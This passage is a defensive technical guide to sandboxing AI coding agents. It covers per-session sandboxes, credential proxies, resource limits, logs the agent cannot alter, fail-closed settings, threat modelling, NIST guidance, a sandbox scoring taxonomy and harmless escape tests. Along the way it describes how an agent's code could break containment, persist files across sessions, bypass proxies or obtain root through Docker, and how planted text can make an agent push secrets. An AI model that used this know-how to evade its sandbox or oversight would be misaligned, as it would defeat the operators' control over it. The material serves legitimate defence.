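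The same applies to build scripts, test settings and editor tasks. `svc` should read a finished workspace only as data. It should have the launcher run every program that uses the workspace, including Git, as `runner` in a container. If `svc` needs a commit, it can get the changes as text and apply them to a clean copy of the repository whose `.git` directory the agent never had access to. It should still not run project code there, because the changes may include a malicious test.

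### A fresh sandbox for each session

This cleanup is simpler if nothing is reused. Bos recommends that GitHub's runners handle one job and then be discarded. Podala Narasimha recommends one short-lived sandbox per session, because a sandbox that persists across users can carry contamination from one user to the next. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, but the reasoning is sound, because an attacker cannot leave a file for a later session if the storage no longer exists. The main objection is the time it takes to start a new sandbox.

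Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, has a project for managing such sandboxes. According to Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, the project creates, pauses and deletes sandboxes but relies on gVisor or Kata Containers to isolate them. It can also keep a pool of sandboxes that have already started and give one to a service on request, so the agent doesn't have to wait for its environment (Kubernetes, 2026).

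Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) claims a start-up time of less than one second with such a pool. Cross (2026), in *GKE Agent Sandbox Cuts RL Cold-Starts to Seconds*, reports later figures from Google's own benchmark of training workloads. The time to the first command fell from 45–85 seconds to 1–9 seconds, and the longest wait fell from 7.5 minutes to under 10 seconds. A VM alone starts in a second or two, so most of the original delay probably came from steps such as finding a machine and fetching the image. Docker claims start-up in the "low hundreds of milliseconds" for its cloud sandboxes, according to Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026). These are all vendors' figures, but if they are even roughly right, start-up time is a weak reason to share a sandbox between users.

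The organisation pays for sandboxes that sit idle in a pool, and they can become outdated while they wait. Kubernetes' *Runtime API* describes two policies for when the administrator changes the template. One replaces the waiting sandboxes, while the other leaves them in place, so a security update to the image would not reach them. A request that adds environment variables or storage volumes gets a newly started sandbox instead of a ready one. To keep the speed of the pool, a service should therefore copy in the job's files after it receives the sandbox.

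Automatic expiry may also delete less than an administrator expects. A sandbox has no expiry time unless someone sets one. At expiry, Kubernetes deletes the running container, but by default it keeps the sandbox's record and any storage volumes that belong to it. To remove the files too, the administrator has to set the shutdown policy to `Delete`. Pausing a sandbox also ends its processes but keeps its volumes, so an altered build script would survive the pause even though a malicious background process would not.

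Keeping state has advantages for long tasks. Williams and Nardini (2026), in *Agents are sessions, not requests*, point out that a developer's agent session may stay open all day but works only after a prompt. Google's system parks idle sessions while preserving their files and memory, which they say cuts computing costs by up to 40%. Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* describes sandboxes that sleep when idle and wake on the next request. An agent that got a fresh sandbox after every pause would lose any running programs and have to reinstall its packages.

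Within one user's task, these savings probably justify keeping the sandbox, because a later command can already use most of what an earlier one could. Between tasks, the service can keep what it needs, such as a reviewed branch and a read-only store of packages that a trusted process downloaded, and delete the rest. Between users, it should keep nothing that the agent's code could write to. In Cloudflare's sandboxes, requests that supply the same name reach the same sandbox, whoever sends them. If a service reused a name such as `agent-session-47` for a second customer, that customer's agent could read the first customer's files and run whatever the first agent had left there. The service should generate a new random name for each session and check which user the session belongs to before every request.

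## Setting up and maintaining the separation

Discarding a sandbox after each session saves cleanup work, but an administrator still has to maintain the accounts, images and limits that every new sandbox depends on. On a dedicated server, most of this work is ordinary Linux administration. It is harder on a developer's own computer, where a change made for the agent can break other software.

### Accounts, access and credentials

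To set up the running example, the administrator creates `svc` and `runner` as system accounts without passwords. `useradd` normally gives system accounts no subordinate UIDs, so the administrator adds them with `usermod --add-subuids 100000-165535 runner` and adds subordinate GIDs the same way. If a rootless Docker daemon runs as `runner`, the account also needs lingering, a systemd setting that keeps its background programs running when nobody is logged in to it. A written list of UID ranges helps prevent overlaps. The next account that starts containers could have a range beginning at 165536.

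After revoking access to a file, the administrator also has to restart the affected processes. Linux checks a file's permissions when a process opens it, so a process that already has the file open can go on reading it. A process also keeps the groups it had when it started, so if the administrator removes `runner` from a group, its running processes keep that group's rights.

To replace the service's model token, the administrator installs the new token in `/srv/agent`, restarts `svc`, checks that it works, and then revokes the old token with the provider. Deleting the old file does not disable copies of the token. If a proxy holds the other credentials, the administrator has only one copy of each to replace, whereas replacing credentials stored inside sandboxes may mean recreating every sandbox.

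Separate accounts can add credentials that need protecting. Codex on Windows stores passwords for its two sandbox accounts. OpenAI's *Commit Graph*, a record of changes to the Windows sandbox's code, describes a bug in which setup encrypted these passwords as an administrator, but Codex later tried to decrypt them as an ordinary user. In January 2026, OpenAI switched to encryption that any account on the machine can undo and moved the password file to a folder that the sandbox accounts cannot read. The folder's ACL now keeps the passwords from the agent's code, so an administrator who resets its permissions could expose them.

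### Updating the host, the images and the sandbox

A container host needs updates to its kernel, container software and images. A VM adds a guest kernel and a hypervisor to update. A new kernel normally takes effect only after a reboot, so the administrator has to stop running jobs or wait for them to finish. A rebuilt image protects only new containers, because running ones keep their old libraries.

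Locking down the container also moves work from the agent to the administrator. If the agent cannot install system packages, the administrator has to add missing tools and apply security fixes to the image. It is sensible to rebuild the image on a schedule and run one known project in it before using it for real jobs.

The sandbox software needs patches too. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* records a flaw in Codex that let a directory chosen by the model determine the sandbox's boundary. Codex 0.39.0 fixed it by basing the boundary on the directory where the user started the session. In the running example, the launcher should likewise build the workspace's path from the job number and ignore any path the model suggests.

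Updates can also stop a sandbox from working. *Codex Desktop for Windows*, a report on OpenAI's user forum, lists a change that OpenAI merged on 20 May 2026 and a bug report from two days later. According to the bug report, Windows now treated Codex's setup helper as an installer and demanded administrator rights. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the update caused the fault. A team that depends on the sandbox should therefore test each update on a few machines first, while still installing security fixes quickly.

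### Limits on memory, processors and disk

The agent's code can disrupt a server without reading a single secret. A test with an endless loop can occupy every processor, and a program that keeps copying itself can use up the available process numbers. The administrator might start with these limits for each job and adjust them after watching normal use:

| Resource | Example limit | What happens at the limit |
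|---|---|---|
| Memory | 4 GB, with no swap space | The kernel kills a process in the container |
| Processor time | 2 cores | The job slows down |
| Processes and threads | 512 | Attempts to start another one fail |
| Disk | 10 GB and 500,000 files | Attempts to write more data or create files fail |
| Running time | 30 minutes per command | The launcher kills the job's processes |

Suppose the server has 32 GB of memory and the administrator reserves 4 GB for `svc` and the operating system. The remaining 28 GB is enough for seven jobs at their full limit of 4 GB each. The administrator can run more if few jobs reach that limit at once, but should then cap `runner`'s total memory to protect `svc` in case too many do. Root can set this cap through systemd, and neither the agent's code nor the rootless daemon can raise it.

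Disk space is harder to limit than memory or processes because control groups do not cap stored files. A disk quota for `runner` counts only files owned by UID 991, so it excludes files from container UID 1000, which belong to UID 100999 in a rootless container. A project quota, available on ext4 and XFS, can count all files created under one directory, whatever UID owns them. A fixed-size disk for each job is simpler and doesn't depend on how the file system labels files. The limit on the number of files matters because millions of empty files can exhaust some file systems while using little space.

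Limits that are too low waste the agent's time. If the kernel kills a compiler for using too much memory, the model may receive only a build error and start changing correct code. The launcher should report which limit the job reached, so that `svc` can include that limit in the next prompt.

A developer who uses bubblewrap has to add these limits separately, because bubblewrap restricts what a process can see and reach but not how much memory it uses. The developer can start the whole agent through `systemd-run` with a memory limit.

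### Keeping records that the agent cannot alter

The log in `/srv/agent` needs protection from an attacker who controls `svc`. The service can send each entry to a logging service that runs as root, which stores the entry and forwards a copy to another machine. The attacker could then add false entries but not remove earlier ones, provided that `svc` has no permission to delete anything on the other machine.

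The launcher should send its own entries, with the job number, the command, the time and the result. If `svc` later hides a command, the launcher's entries will still contain it. An attacker who controls both programs can falsify both sets of new entries, but the proxy's record of network connections may still show what happened.

Commands and their output often contain secrets and personal files, so a complete log is another store of sensitive data for the administrator to protect. Logging the commands but only part of their output is a reasonable compromise. The administrator also has to decide how long to keep the entries, and limit their size so that a job cannot fill the log's disk by printing text.

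### Codex's setup on Windows and what it broke

Products such as Codex can automate much of this work, but the automation can go wrong. On Windows, OpenAI put the setup tasks that need administrator rights in a separate program so that `codex.exe` could keep running without those rights.

Changing ACLs can be slow because Windows may have to update many files in a large workspace. Wiesen explains that Codex therefore grants the sandbox accounts read access in the background, so the user does not have to wait. But some commands cannot start in a workspace until the account can read every folder on the path to it. In December 2025, OpenAI added a temporary link from the sandbox account's own folder to the workspace, which Codex uses until the background work ends.

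The same record of changes lists other faults that a developer would find hard to diagnose. Setup failed on non-English versions of Windows because it looked for groups such as "Administrators" by their English names. ACLs also drifted from the settings Codex needed, and in January 2026 OpenAI made setup run again on machines with the experimental sandbox. Codex hides its two accounts where it can, but a company that audits local accounts should expect to find them.

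According to OpenAI's Windows guide, company policy on a managed machine can block setup by forbidding new local users, new groups or firewall changes. Setup can also appear to succeed, but every command then fails with Windows error 1385 because policy denies the new accounts the type of logon they need. The developer has to ask the IT department to grant the logon right. Until then, OpenAI suggests using the weaker sandbox, which needs no extra accounts. A working sandbox can also fail later, according to the guide, if someone moves a repository or changes the machine's permissions or policies.

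#### The February 2026 complaints

The side effects were more serious than the failed setups. Gadget Hacks' *OpenAI Codex Windows Sandbox* describes a GitHub issue from February 2026 in which users found that Codex had given its accounts access to all of `C:\Users`, and sometimes to entire secondary drives. SSH logins stopped working because OpenSSH on Windows rejects a private key that other accounts can read. One user traced two more faults to the same changes. Copy-protected video failed in the Vivaldi browser, and Cricut Design Space, a program for craft cutting machines, could not start its helper processes.

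Reinstalling the affected programs did not fix the faults, but removing Codex's ACL entries by hand did. This is fairly good evidence that the entries caused the faults, although it comes from users' reports. Uninstalling Codex also left its entries behind.

According to Gadget Hacks, OpenAI replied that broad read access was unlikely to change soon and that users who objected could choose the weaker sandbox. The weaker sandbox doesn't grant access to extra accounts, so it should avoid the SSH fault. However, the agent could still read the developer's files, because the weaker sandbox reads files as the developer.

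OpenAI fixed the SSH problem in a code change dated 26 February 2026, *don't grant sandbox read access to ~/.ssh and a few other dirs*. The change names issue 12226 in Codex's tracker, which is probably the issue that Gadget Hacks describes, since both concern SSH keys and the number fits a February date. Instead of requesting access to the profile as one folder, Codex now listed the profile's contents and requested access to each item except ten folders, including `.ssh`, `.aws`, `.azure`, `.kube` and `.docker`. If it could not list the contents, it requested access to the whole profile.

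A fixed list could not cover keys in unusual places. OpenAI's *windows-sandbox-rs* describes a second pair of changes in April. One stopped Codex from granting access to the profile folder itself. The other made Codex read the user's SSH configuration and skip any top-level folder that contains the keys, certificates or other files named there. For example, if the configuration names `~/.keys/devbox`, Codex does not change the ACL of `.keys`.

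Gadget Hacks wrote in May that nobody had confirmed whether Codex now protected SSH keys or had narrowed its access to the profile. The code shows that OpenAI had made progress on both by then, although reading the code isn't enough to confirm that every installation behaves correctly. The agent can still read most of the profile, including any `.env` files in a project folder elsewhere on the machine. Neither change, as OpenAI describes it, removes ACL entries left by older versions. A company should therefore install Codex on a test machine, compare the ACLs before and after, try an SSH login, and then uninstall Codex and check for leftover entries.

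### When the sandbox cannot start

If a sandbox fails to start, a product can refuse to run the command, run it under weaker limits, or run it with none. Cowork does not run shell commands when its VM is unavailable. Codex offers its weaker Windows sandbox if the stronger sandbox's setup fails or the user declines it. Claude Code is the least strict of the three because, by default, it shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. According to Anthropic's documentation as of June 2026, it does this both on unsupported platforms and when a required package is missing.

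That default suits someone who is trying out Claude Code and reads the warning, but it is dangerous for an unattended job, where nobody may see the warning. If the job also uses `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which skips nearly all approval prompts, and a package is missing, little prevents the model from doing anything the account can do.

Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes Claude Code refuse to start if the sandbox is unavailable. Anthropic intends this for managed deployments that require sandboxing as a security gate. Unattended build machines and developers who rely on the sandbox in place of approval prompts should use it too. The drawback is that one missing package stops all work with Claude Code on that machine until someone installs it.

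The setting does not cover a sandbox that starts but blocks a particular command. In that case, Claude may ask to run the command again outside the sandbox, with the user's approval. A second setting turns this off, so an administrator who wants a strict sandbox needs all three of these lines:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
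  }
}
```

Claude Code's sandbox does not run on native Windows, so the administrator has to exclude Windows machines from this policy or have their users run Claude Code in WSL2 or a container. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, bubblewrap may also need permission to create user namespaces. Anthropic provides an AppArmor profile that grants this permission to bubblewrap alone. OpenAI suggests a similar profile for Codex and, if that fails, a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine. That command is broader than necessary, and as given it lasts only until the next reboot, after which the sandbox may fail again. An administrator should test whether blocked namespaces trigger the hard failure, because Anthropic describes it in terms of missing packages and unsupported platforms.

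Codex has become stricter about restrictions it cannot enforce. In February 2026, OpenAI prepared its software for rules that limit which files the agent may read, before the Linux and Windows sandboxes could enforce them. On those systems, Codex returned an error when someone requested such a rule, instead of silently allowing wider access. Two forum reports describe a similar result when the Windows setup helper could not start, and both users lost working time. In one user's report of Windows error 740, the requested command never ran, and *Codex Desktop for Windows* notes that Codex did not fall back to running without restrictions.

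In the running example, the launcher should refuse any job whose container, memory limit or network block it cannot set up. `svc` can then report the failed step to the user, because the agent loop does not depend on the container.

### What endpoint security software can see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their computers to monitor processes and files for signs of an attack. It can often stop a process during the attack. Companies that evaluated Cowork asked why their EDR could not monitor activity inside it. Anthropic answered that the VM isolation that contains Claude also blocks the EDR. The EDR can detect one hypervisor process, but not the commands that run in the guest.

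As a substitute, Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. Administrators can use the logs to help reconstruct a leak, but not to stop it while it is happening. The logs also contain only what the product's designers chose to record, while an EDR can observe processes they didn't anticipate. Some companies have to prove to auditors that they monitor every computer, and exported logs may not satisfy that requirement.

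A company could also install its EDR in the guest, if the product allows it, but that adds a program to maintain in every image, and code with root in the guest could switch it off. Monitoring the connections between guest and host is more robust. The proxy can report connections to unusual destinations as they happen, and the host's EDR can still inspect files that the guest writes to a shared folder, although it may not identify which command wrote them.

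Ordinary containers reduce visibility much less because their processes run on the host's kernel, where the host's security software can monitor them. Separate accounts also help. On the example server, a process with UID 991 belongs to the agent, the launcher or the container software, so alerts can treat it differently from an employee's process. A company with strict monitoring rules may have reason to prefer containers, but it has to weigh this visibility against the greater risk of a shared kernel.

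### Friction and settings that users cannot change

People switch off a sandbox that gets in their way. Seven of the 33 current and former sandbox users in Prasakis's survey had stopped using one, and some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected describe people doing the same. This is limited evidence, but product designers have acted on it. Codex, for example, allows broad read access, which gives up some secrecy so that tools work without extra setup.

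Anthropic argues for fixed limits when users lack the knowledge to judge an exception, as many Cowork users do. Experience does not seem to remove the problem, since Anthropic's data show that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works only if the user notices the mistake in time, and a command can leak a key in less than a second. A fixed limit also protects other people, since one user's exception on a shared server may expose everyone's work.

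Users may get around fixed limits if they have another way to finish the task. If an administrator blocks a necessary package and takes a week to approve it, a developer may run a different agent on a personal laptop, where the organization's limits and logging don't apply. Fixed limits therefore require someone to approve reasonable requests quickly, and this ongoing work isn't apparent from a product's settings page.

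The products also differ in how completely an administrator can lock the limits. For on-off settings, Claude Code uses the company's value and ignores the developer's. For lists, it normally combines both. According to Anthropic, an administrator can make it ignore developers' additions to the lists of readable paths and allowed domains, but not to `excludedCommands`, the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. Docker does not work inside the sandbox, so Anthropic suggests adding it to that list. If the developer can use the machine's standard Docker daemon, this gives the agent a way to obtain root, subject only to the approval rules that still apply.

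OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that once an administrator lists the permission profiles that Codex users may select, Codex denies all others, including built-in profiles added in future versions. This is safer when the product changes often, because a new feature stays off until someone has reviewed it, but the administrator gets more requests.

A company can centrally manage the settings that could harm other people and leave the rest to developers. It can require the sandbox, block credential folders and control the network, while developers choose additional writable folders within their own projects. It should not let them add a folder such as `~/bin` if it holds programs that they run outside the sandbox, because the agent could replace one of those programs.

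### One developer, a team server and a hosted service

The amount of administrative work depends on whose files and credentials the agent's code could reach. The table assumes the developer owns the laptop, the team server follows the running example, and the hosted service gives each customer a separate VM.

| Work | Single developer | Team server | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts and UID ranges | Can drop, by using bubblewrap or a ready-made sandbox | Needed | Needed on the host, but software can assign them |
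| Resource limits | One memory limit is often enough | Needed for each job | Needed for each job and each customer |
| Image upkeep | Can drop, if the agent uses the laptop's tools | Needed | Needed, with guest kernels too |
| Credential rotation | The developer's own keys | The service's keys | The service's keys, plus short-lived ones for each session |
| Logs on another machine | Can drop | Needed | Needed, with customers' records kept apart |
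| Centrally enforced settings | Can drop | One file that only root can edit | Part of the service |
| Checking for side effects on desktop programs | Needed | Can drop | Can drop |

A developer working alone can skip the most work but has nobody else to notice mistakes. The essential tasks are to keep the agent updated, hide credential folders from it, make it refuse to run without its sandbox, and keep a backup it cannot reach. If an employer owns the laptop, central settings and endpoint monitoring apply again, as do company policies that may block setup.

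A team server avoids the problems that Codex had on Windows because nobody uses the server as a desktop. The administrator can choose the accounts, packages and permissions once for all jobs. If the team's members trust one another, their jobs can share a UID range and don't each need a VM. Someone still has to apply updates and answer requests for new tools, and a small team may find this ongoing work harder than the initial setup.

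A hosted service has no access to the customer's computer, so it needs no ACL changes or administrator prompts there, but it must protect its own infrastructure. Anthropic says most of its security work before launching code execution in claude.ai went into network configuration, authentication between internal services and the software that manages containers. A company that rents sandboxes can leave the host, the hypervisor and spare capacity to the provider, but it is still responsible for its images, credentials, network rules and the check that connects each user to the right sandbox.

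## How security reviewers assess such designs

Security reviewers look for gaps in a sandbox before an attacker does, because a sandbox can run a thousand harmless jobs and still have a gap that a hostile program would find on its first attempt. They work out what an attacker could reach and compare the design with published guidance. They also run tests, since a setting doesn't always do what the administrator intended.

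### From assets to failed boundaries

Reviewers start by listing the assets, the things worth protecting. In the running example, these are the project in `/srv/work/7`, other users' projects, the model token and conversations that `svc` holds, the GitHub token that the proxy holds, and the host itself. Podala Narasimha, writing about agents that manage Kubernetes clusters, adds two that are easy to forget: the agent's memory, where a planted instruction can influence later sessions, and the audit trail, which shows who did what.

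Next, the reviewer lists who or what might cause harm. Podala Narasimha's list includes planted text, the model's own mistakes, an attacker who runs or takes over a tool server, and a user who tries to exceed their own permissions through the agent.

In the running example, the dishonest user is a threat because `svc` can run commands in every job's container. If `svc` does not check who owns a job, the owner of job 7 could ask about job 8 and receive its files. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own greater rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

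A small project can use a shorter list of failures. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* lists only three, each specific enough to turn into a test: an agent that reads a stored login file to save the user a step, one that obeys a hidden request for cloud keys in an incoming security report, and one that inherits keys through environment variables.

The reviewer then draws the trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parts with different rights. Job 7's output crosses one to reach `svc`, and `svc`'s requests cross another to reach the launcher. For each boundary, the reviewer notes which component enforces it and whether the design has to trust that component. Podala Narasimha trusts the kernel, the container runtime and the policy software, but not the model, the agent process or the code it generates.

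The reviewer then assumes that the agent's code is hostile. This assumption, which Podala Narasimha phrases as "we grant the attacker the agent", avoids a long argument about how often prompt injection succeeds. To help find the most dangerous jobs, the reviewer can use a quick check that Simon Willison popularised and Meta formalised as the "Agents Rule of Two". The reviewer looks for any session that combines untrusted input, access to sensitive data or privileged actions, and a way to communicate externally or change something, because serious harm typically requires all three.

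Job 7 reads files that strangers may have written, and it can push a branch to GitHub. If the project is public and the workspace holds no secrets, the session has no sensitive access, and an injection can do little more than damage the branch. If the project is private, the session also has sensitive access and therefore all three properties, so the reviewer should find out who can read `agent/7`.

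Finally, the reviewer assumes each boundary fails in turn. The table below rates the effect of each failure for one version of the running example. The launcher and a rootless Docker daemon run as `runner`, and the agent's code keeps UID 991 in its container. The container has no network, only a socket to a proxy that runs under its own account. "Low" means the attacker gains nothing new, "medium" means the harm stays within job 7's project, "high" means it reaches other people's work or a credential, and "critical" means it reaches the whole host.

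| What fails | Enforcing component | What the attacker can then reach | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | `/srv/work/7`, the branch `agent/7` and the model's next prompt | Medium |
| Check of the command's text | `svc`'s policy | Nothing more, because every command runs under the same limits | Low |
| Permissions on `/srv/agent` | Kernel, using the modes the administrator set | Nothing more, while the container hides the directory | Low |
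| Container's view of files and processes | Kernel, using the launcher's settings | Everything `runner` can reach, including all workspaces, the launcher, the container daemon and the host's network | High |
| Rules on outgoing requests | Proxy | Other internet sites, and anything the GitHub token allows | High |
| Safe handling of the job's output | `svc`'s own code | The model token, every user's conversations and commands in any job's container | High |
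| Limits on `svc`'s requests | Launcher's own code | For an attacker who already controls `svc`, any mount or network that `runner` can give a container | High |
| Removal of old files | Cleaning container | The next job that uses the directory | High |
| Host kernel | Its own code | Both tokens, every job and the local logs | Critical |

A control rated "low" in this table can still matter. For example, the permissions on `/srv/agent` protect the token if the container fails. The reviewer should therefore repeat the exercise with pairs of failures and look for pairs that share a cause, such as the container's view and the file permissions, which both depend on the host's kernel.

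The table also leaves out likelihood. A kernel flaw would be the worst failure, but `svc` interprets hostile output after every command, and far fewer people have examined its code than the kernel's. Before launching code execution in claude.ai, Anthropic likewise focused its review on the parts it had built itself. In the running example, the custom-built parts are `svc`'s output handling, the launcher and the proxy rules.

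The reviewer should also look for a way around each control. In Podala Narasimha's design, a gateway checks an agent's requests to a Kubernetes cluster, and the cluster's own server checks them again. The second check still applies if an attacker steals a token and skips the gateway. In the running example, the limit on the GitHub token is the second check.

### Comparing the design with published guidance

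No single standard covers this design, so reviewers have to combine several. NIST, the US standards institute, published its *Application Container Security Guide* (SP 800-190) in 2017. The guide covers risks and countermeasures for images, registries (the servers that store images), orchestrators, containers and the host's operating system. In it, NIST advises keeping containers of different sensitivity on different hosts, which applies directly to a service with several customers.

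SP 800-190 mostly concerns programs that an organisation builds, scans for known flaws and approves before running them. An agent writes its code after the container has started, so scanning the image cannot detect flaws in that code. Software that learns a container's normal behaviour and reports departures from it will also work poorly when every job is different.

The Docker benchmark from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit organisation, lists settings to check on the host, the daemon, the images and the running containers. Software can check many of them. A reviewer could use the benchmark to confirm that job 7's container has memory and process limits, a non-root user and no access to the Docker socket. Some of the checks are written for the usual root daemon and need adapting for rootless mode.

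The larger problem is that the benchmark checks how an administrator has configured Docker, not what an agent could do with its access. A well-configured container could still hold a GitHub token in an environment variable and have unrestricted internet access.

OWASP, a foundation for software security, covers risks involving the agent in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. One entry is ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution, according to *Agent Code Sandbox Design*. Podala Narasimha aligned a list of ten threats with OWASP's work, and it includes several that a container checklist omits: planted text can change the agent's goal, the agent can use a legitimate tool with harmful arguments, and one agent can impersonate another.

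In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, calls OWASP's material a useful checklist but says it can't produce comparable scores for two sandboxes. A threat's name also doesn't specify the file mode or UID an administrator should set, so the reviewer still has to work out which component stops the threat.

#### NIST's work on agents in 2026

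NIST has started to write security guidance for agents. In January 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*, it asked the public how to assess the security of agents and whether operators can monitor or constrain the environments agents work in. It also plans to adapt SP 800-53, its main catalogue of security controls. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents, but as of October 2026 the only outline available was for predictive AI. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 tells US agencies to write it in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term does not indicate how capable the systems are.

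*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026, is more usable. It contains ten voluntary practices. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include least privilege, single-use infrastructure and a strict network allowlist behind a monitored gateway. The guidance also advises operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The running example already follows most of this advice, although its jobs share a host.

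The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Their definition of an incident covers only "uninstructed" actions, and an action counts as instructed if an attacker directed it. The definition therefore excludes much of what threatens a coding service, such as a planted README that makes the agent push a secret. The recommended controls would still help, but a service that used the definition to decide what to investigate would miss its most likely attack.

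In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, makes the same objection and adds that the NIST document lists the model, harness, host and network as places to monitor, but not identities or access tokens. This omission matters because GitHub's own record of which token pushed which change would survive even if an attacker altered every log on the host.

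NIST's ten principles for agent identity, published on 27 October, fill part of that gap. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, and they call for a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter. The division between `svc` and `runner` serves both purposes. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and it has not yet published its practical guide.

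### Scoring the running example

A checklist can show that a control exists, but usually not how hard it is to bypass. georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, proposes a way to measure this. The taxonomy dates from March 2026, according to TechRadar, and version 1.0 is still awaiting community review. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and gives each a strength from 0 to 4:

- **0:** Nothing enforces a limit.
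- **1:** The sandboxed program can get around the limit, for example by ignoring a proxy address in an environment variable.
- **2:** Separate software enforces the limit, and the operator can change it during the session.
- **3:** The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- **4:** The protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox, as when a container has no network device.

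A separate score from 0 to 3 measures granularity, or how finely an administrator can adjust the limit. A 0 means no control, 1 an on/off switch, 2 a list of permitted items, and 3 rules about the content of each request. Granularity is the second number in the combined rating, so a disabled network is rated 4.1. A proxy that reads each request can be rated 2.3, which is weaker but much more precise.

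Applying the rules in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* to the running example gives these scores:

| Layer | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 2.1 | The container shares the host's kernel |
| Resource limits | 3.2 | The host's kernel enforces them from outside the container |
| Files | 2.2 | Only the workspace is visible, but this depends on the container |
| Network | 2.3 | The only route is a proxy that checks each request |
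| Credentials | 4.3 | The proxy attaches the GitHub token outside the container |
| Actions | 2.3 | The proxy permits pushes only to `agent/7` |
| Records | 2.2 | `svc`, the launcher and the proxy log commands and requests |

The first score, a 2, is debatable. The taxonomy's list of mechanisms gives a strength of 3 to namespaces combined with a seccomp filter, which Docker applies by default. But another rule allows a container to score 3 or more only if there is evidence of something like gVisor, Kata Containers or Firecracker. The score is 2 because a third rule requires choosing the lower score when in doubt.

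This choice affects the result because the taxonomy calculates protection against seven threats from the layer scores. Data theft, for example, counts as addressed if files, network and credentials each have a strength of at least 2. With the scores above, the running example addresses six threats and partly addresses the seventh, privilege escalation, which requires a compute strength of 3. A reviewer who accepted the higher compute score would rate the same server as addressing all seven.

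#### What the scores leave out

Even six out of seven is too high. Data theft counts as addressed, but code in job 7 can still push a private file to `agent/7` in a public repository. Persistence also counts as addressed, although an altered build script in the workspace would outlive the container. The rules include a warning that files in shared directories can survive, but the calculation doesn't account for this.

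The credential score of 4 assumes that escaping from the container would not expose the credential proxy. The taxonomy allows an outside proxy to score higher than the container for this reason, but here the proxy runs on the same host, so an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw also gets the proxy's token. This dependence is visible in the table of failed boundaries but not in the seven separate scores.

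Published product scores also need careful reading, because they describe what a product can do when configured, not what it does by default. georgebuilds gives Claude Code 3.1 for compute isolation, presumably for its strict configuration. Unless someone turns the option off, Claude Code can run commands outside the sandbox, which limits its strength to 1 under the taxonomy's rules.

The taxonomy scores two products used together by taking the higher strength in each layer. E2B, a cloud sandbox, scores 4.1 for compute isolation but only 1.1 for credentials, because code in the sandbox can read them from environment variables. Adding a policy tool called Warden raises the credential score to 2.3. The higher score is correct only if Warden removes the readable copy. If the key stays in an environment variable, code can bypass Warden and read it there, so the score should remain 1.1.

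Coder's chief executive found two further gaps: no layer covers what happens after containment fails, such as an automatic shutdown or the replacement of stolen credentials, and the score for records does not account for how long an alert takes to reach a person. He sells products in this market, but anyone can check both points against the list of layers. He also tried to score the environment in the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident from public statements, but could not score most of it because OpenAI had described the compute isolation only as "highly isolated" and the public account did not mention resource limits or the file boundary. A reviewer can still ask a supplier about each of the seven layers, even if the resulting scores are rough.

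### Harmless acceptance tests

According to TechRadar, nearly every product's score in the taxonomy was inferred from documentation. Those scores are unverified until someone tests the products. An administrator can check the most important limits in an hour, using dummy data and commands that do no damage if they succeed.

For the running example, the administrator puts a fake secret in `/srv/agent/canary` and sets up a test web server, `test.example.org`, that is not on the allowlist. The container commands should go through `svc` and the launcher so that they are subject to the same limits as any other command.

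| Test | In the container | On the host |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden write | `touch /etc/probe` fails | `sudo -u runner touch /srv/agent/probe` fails |
| Forbidden read | `cat /srv/agent/canary` finds no such file | `sudo -u runner cat /srv/agent/canary` gets "Permission denied" |
| Unapproved connection | `curl https://test.example.org` fails, with and without `--noproxy '*'` | The test server's log stays empty |
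| Process that outlives its run | `setsid sleep 7331 &` starts a background process | After the job, `pgrep -f 'sleep 7331'` prints nothing |

The first two tests run both in the container and on the host because the container can hide a mistake in the permissions. If someone had set `/srv/agent` to mode 755 and the canary to 644, the test in the container would still pass, and only the one on the host would reveal the error. The `--noproxy` option makes `curl` ignore the proxy settings, as a malicious program would. Without it, the test shows only that a program that follows the proxy settings uses the proxy.

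Every test also needs a matching action that should succeed. If the image doesn't contain `curl`, for example, the forbidden connection fails whether or not the sandbox blocks it. The administrator should write a file in `/workspace`, connect to an approved site, and confirm that `pgrep` finds the `sleep` process while the job is running.

The last test searches for leftovers. The administrator creates an empty file, `/root/start`, before the job and runs this command as root after the clean-up:

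```bash
find / -xdev -cnewer /root/start \( -uid 991 -o -uid +99999 -uid -165536 \)
```

The `find` command lists files that belong to `runner` or its subordinate UIDs and have changed since the test began. The `-cnewer` option checks when the kernel last recorded a change to the file's metadata. The agent's code runs as an ordinary user, so it can backdate a file's modification time but not this one. `-xdev` keeps the search on one file system, so the administrator has to repeat it for any others. Docker's own storage will also appear in the results, and comparing them with those from an empty job shows what the test left behind.

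#### Adapting the tests to a product

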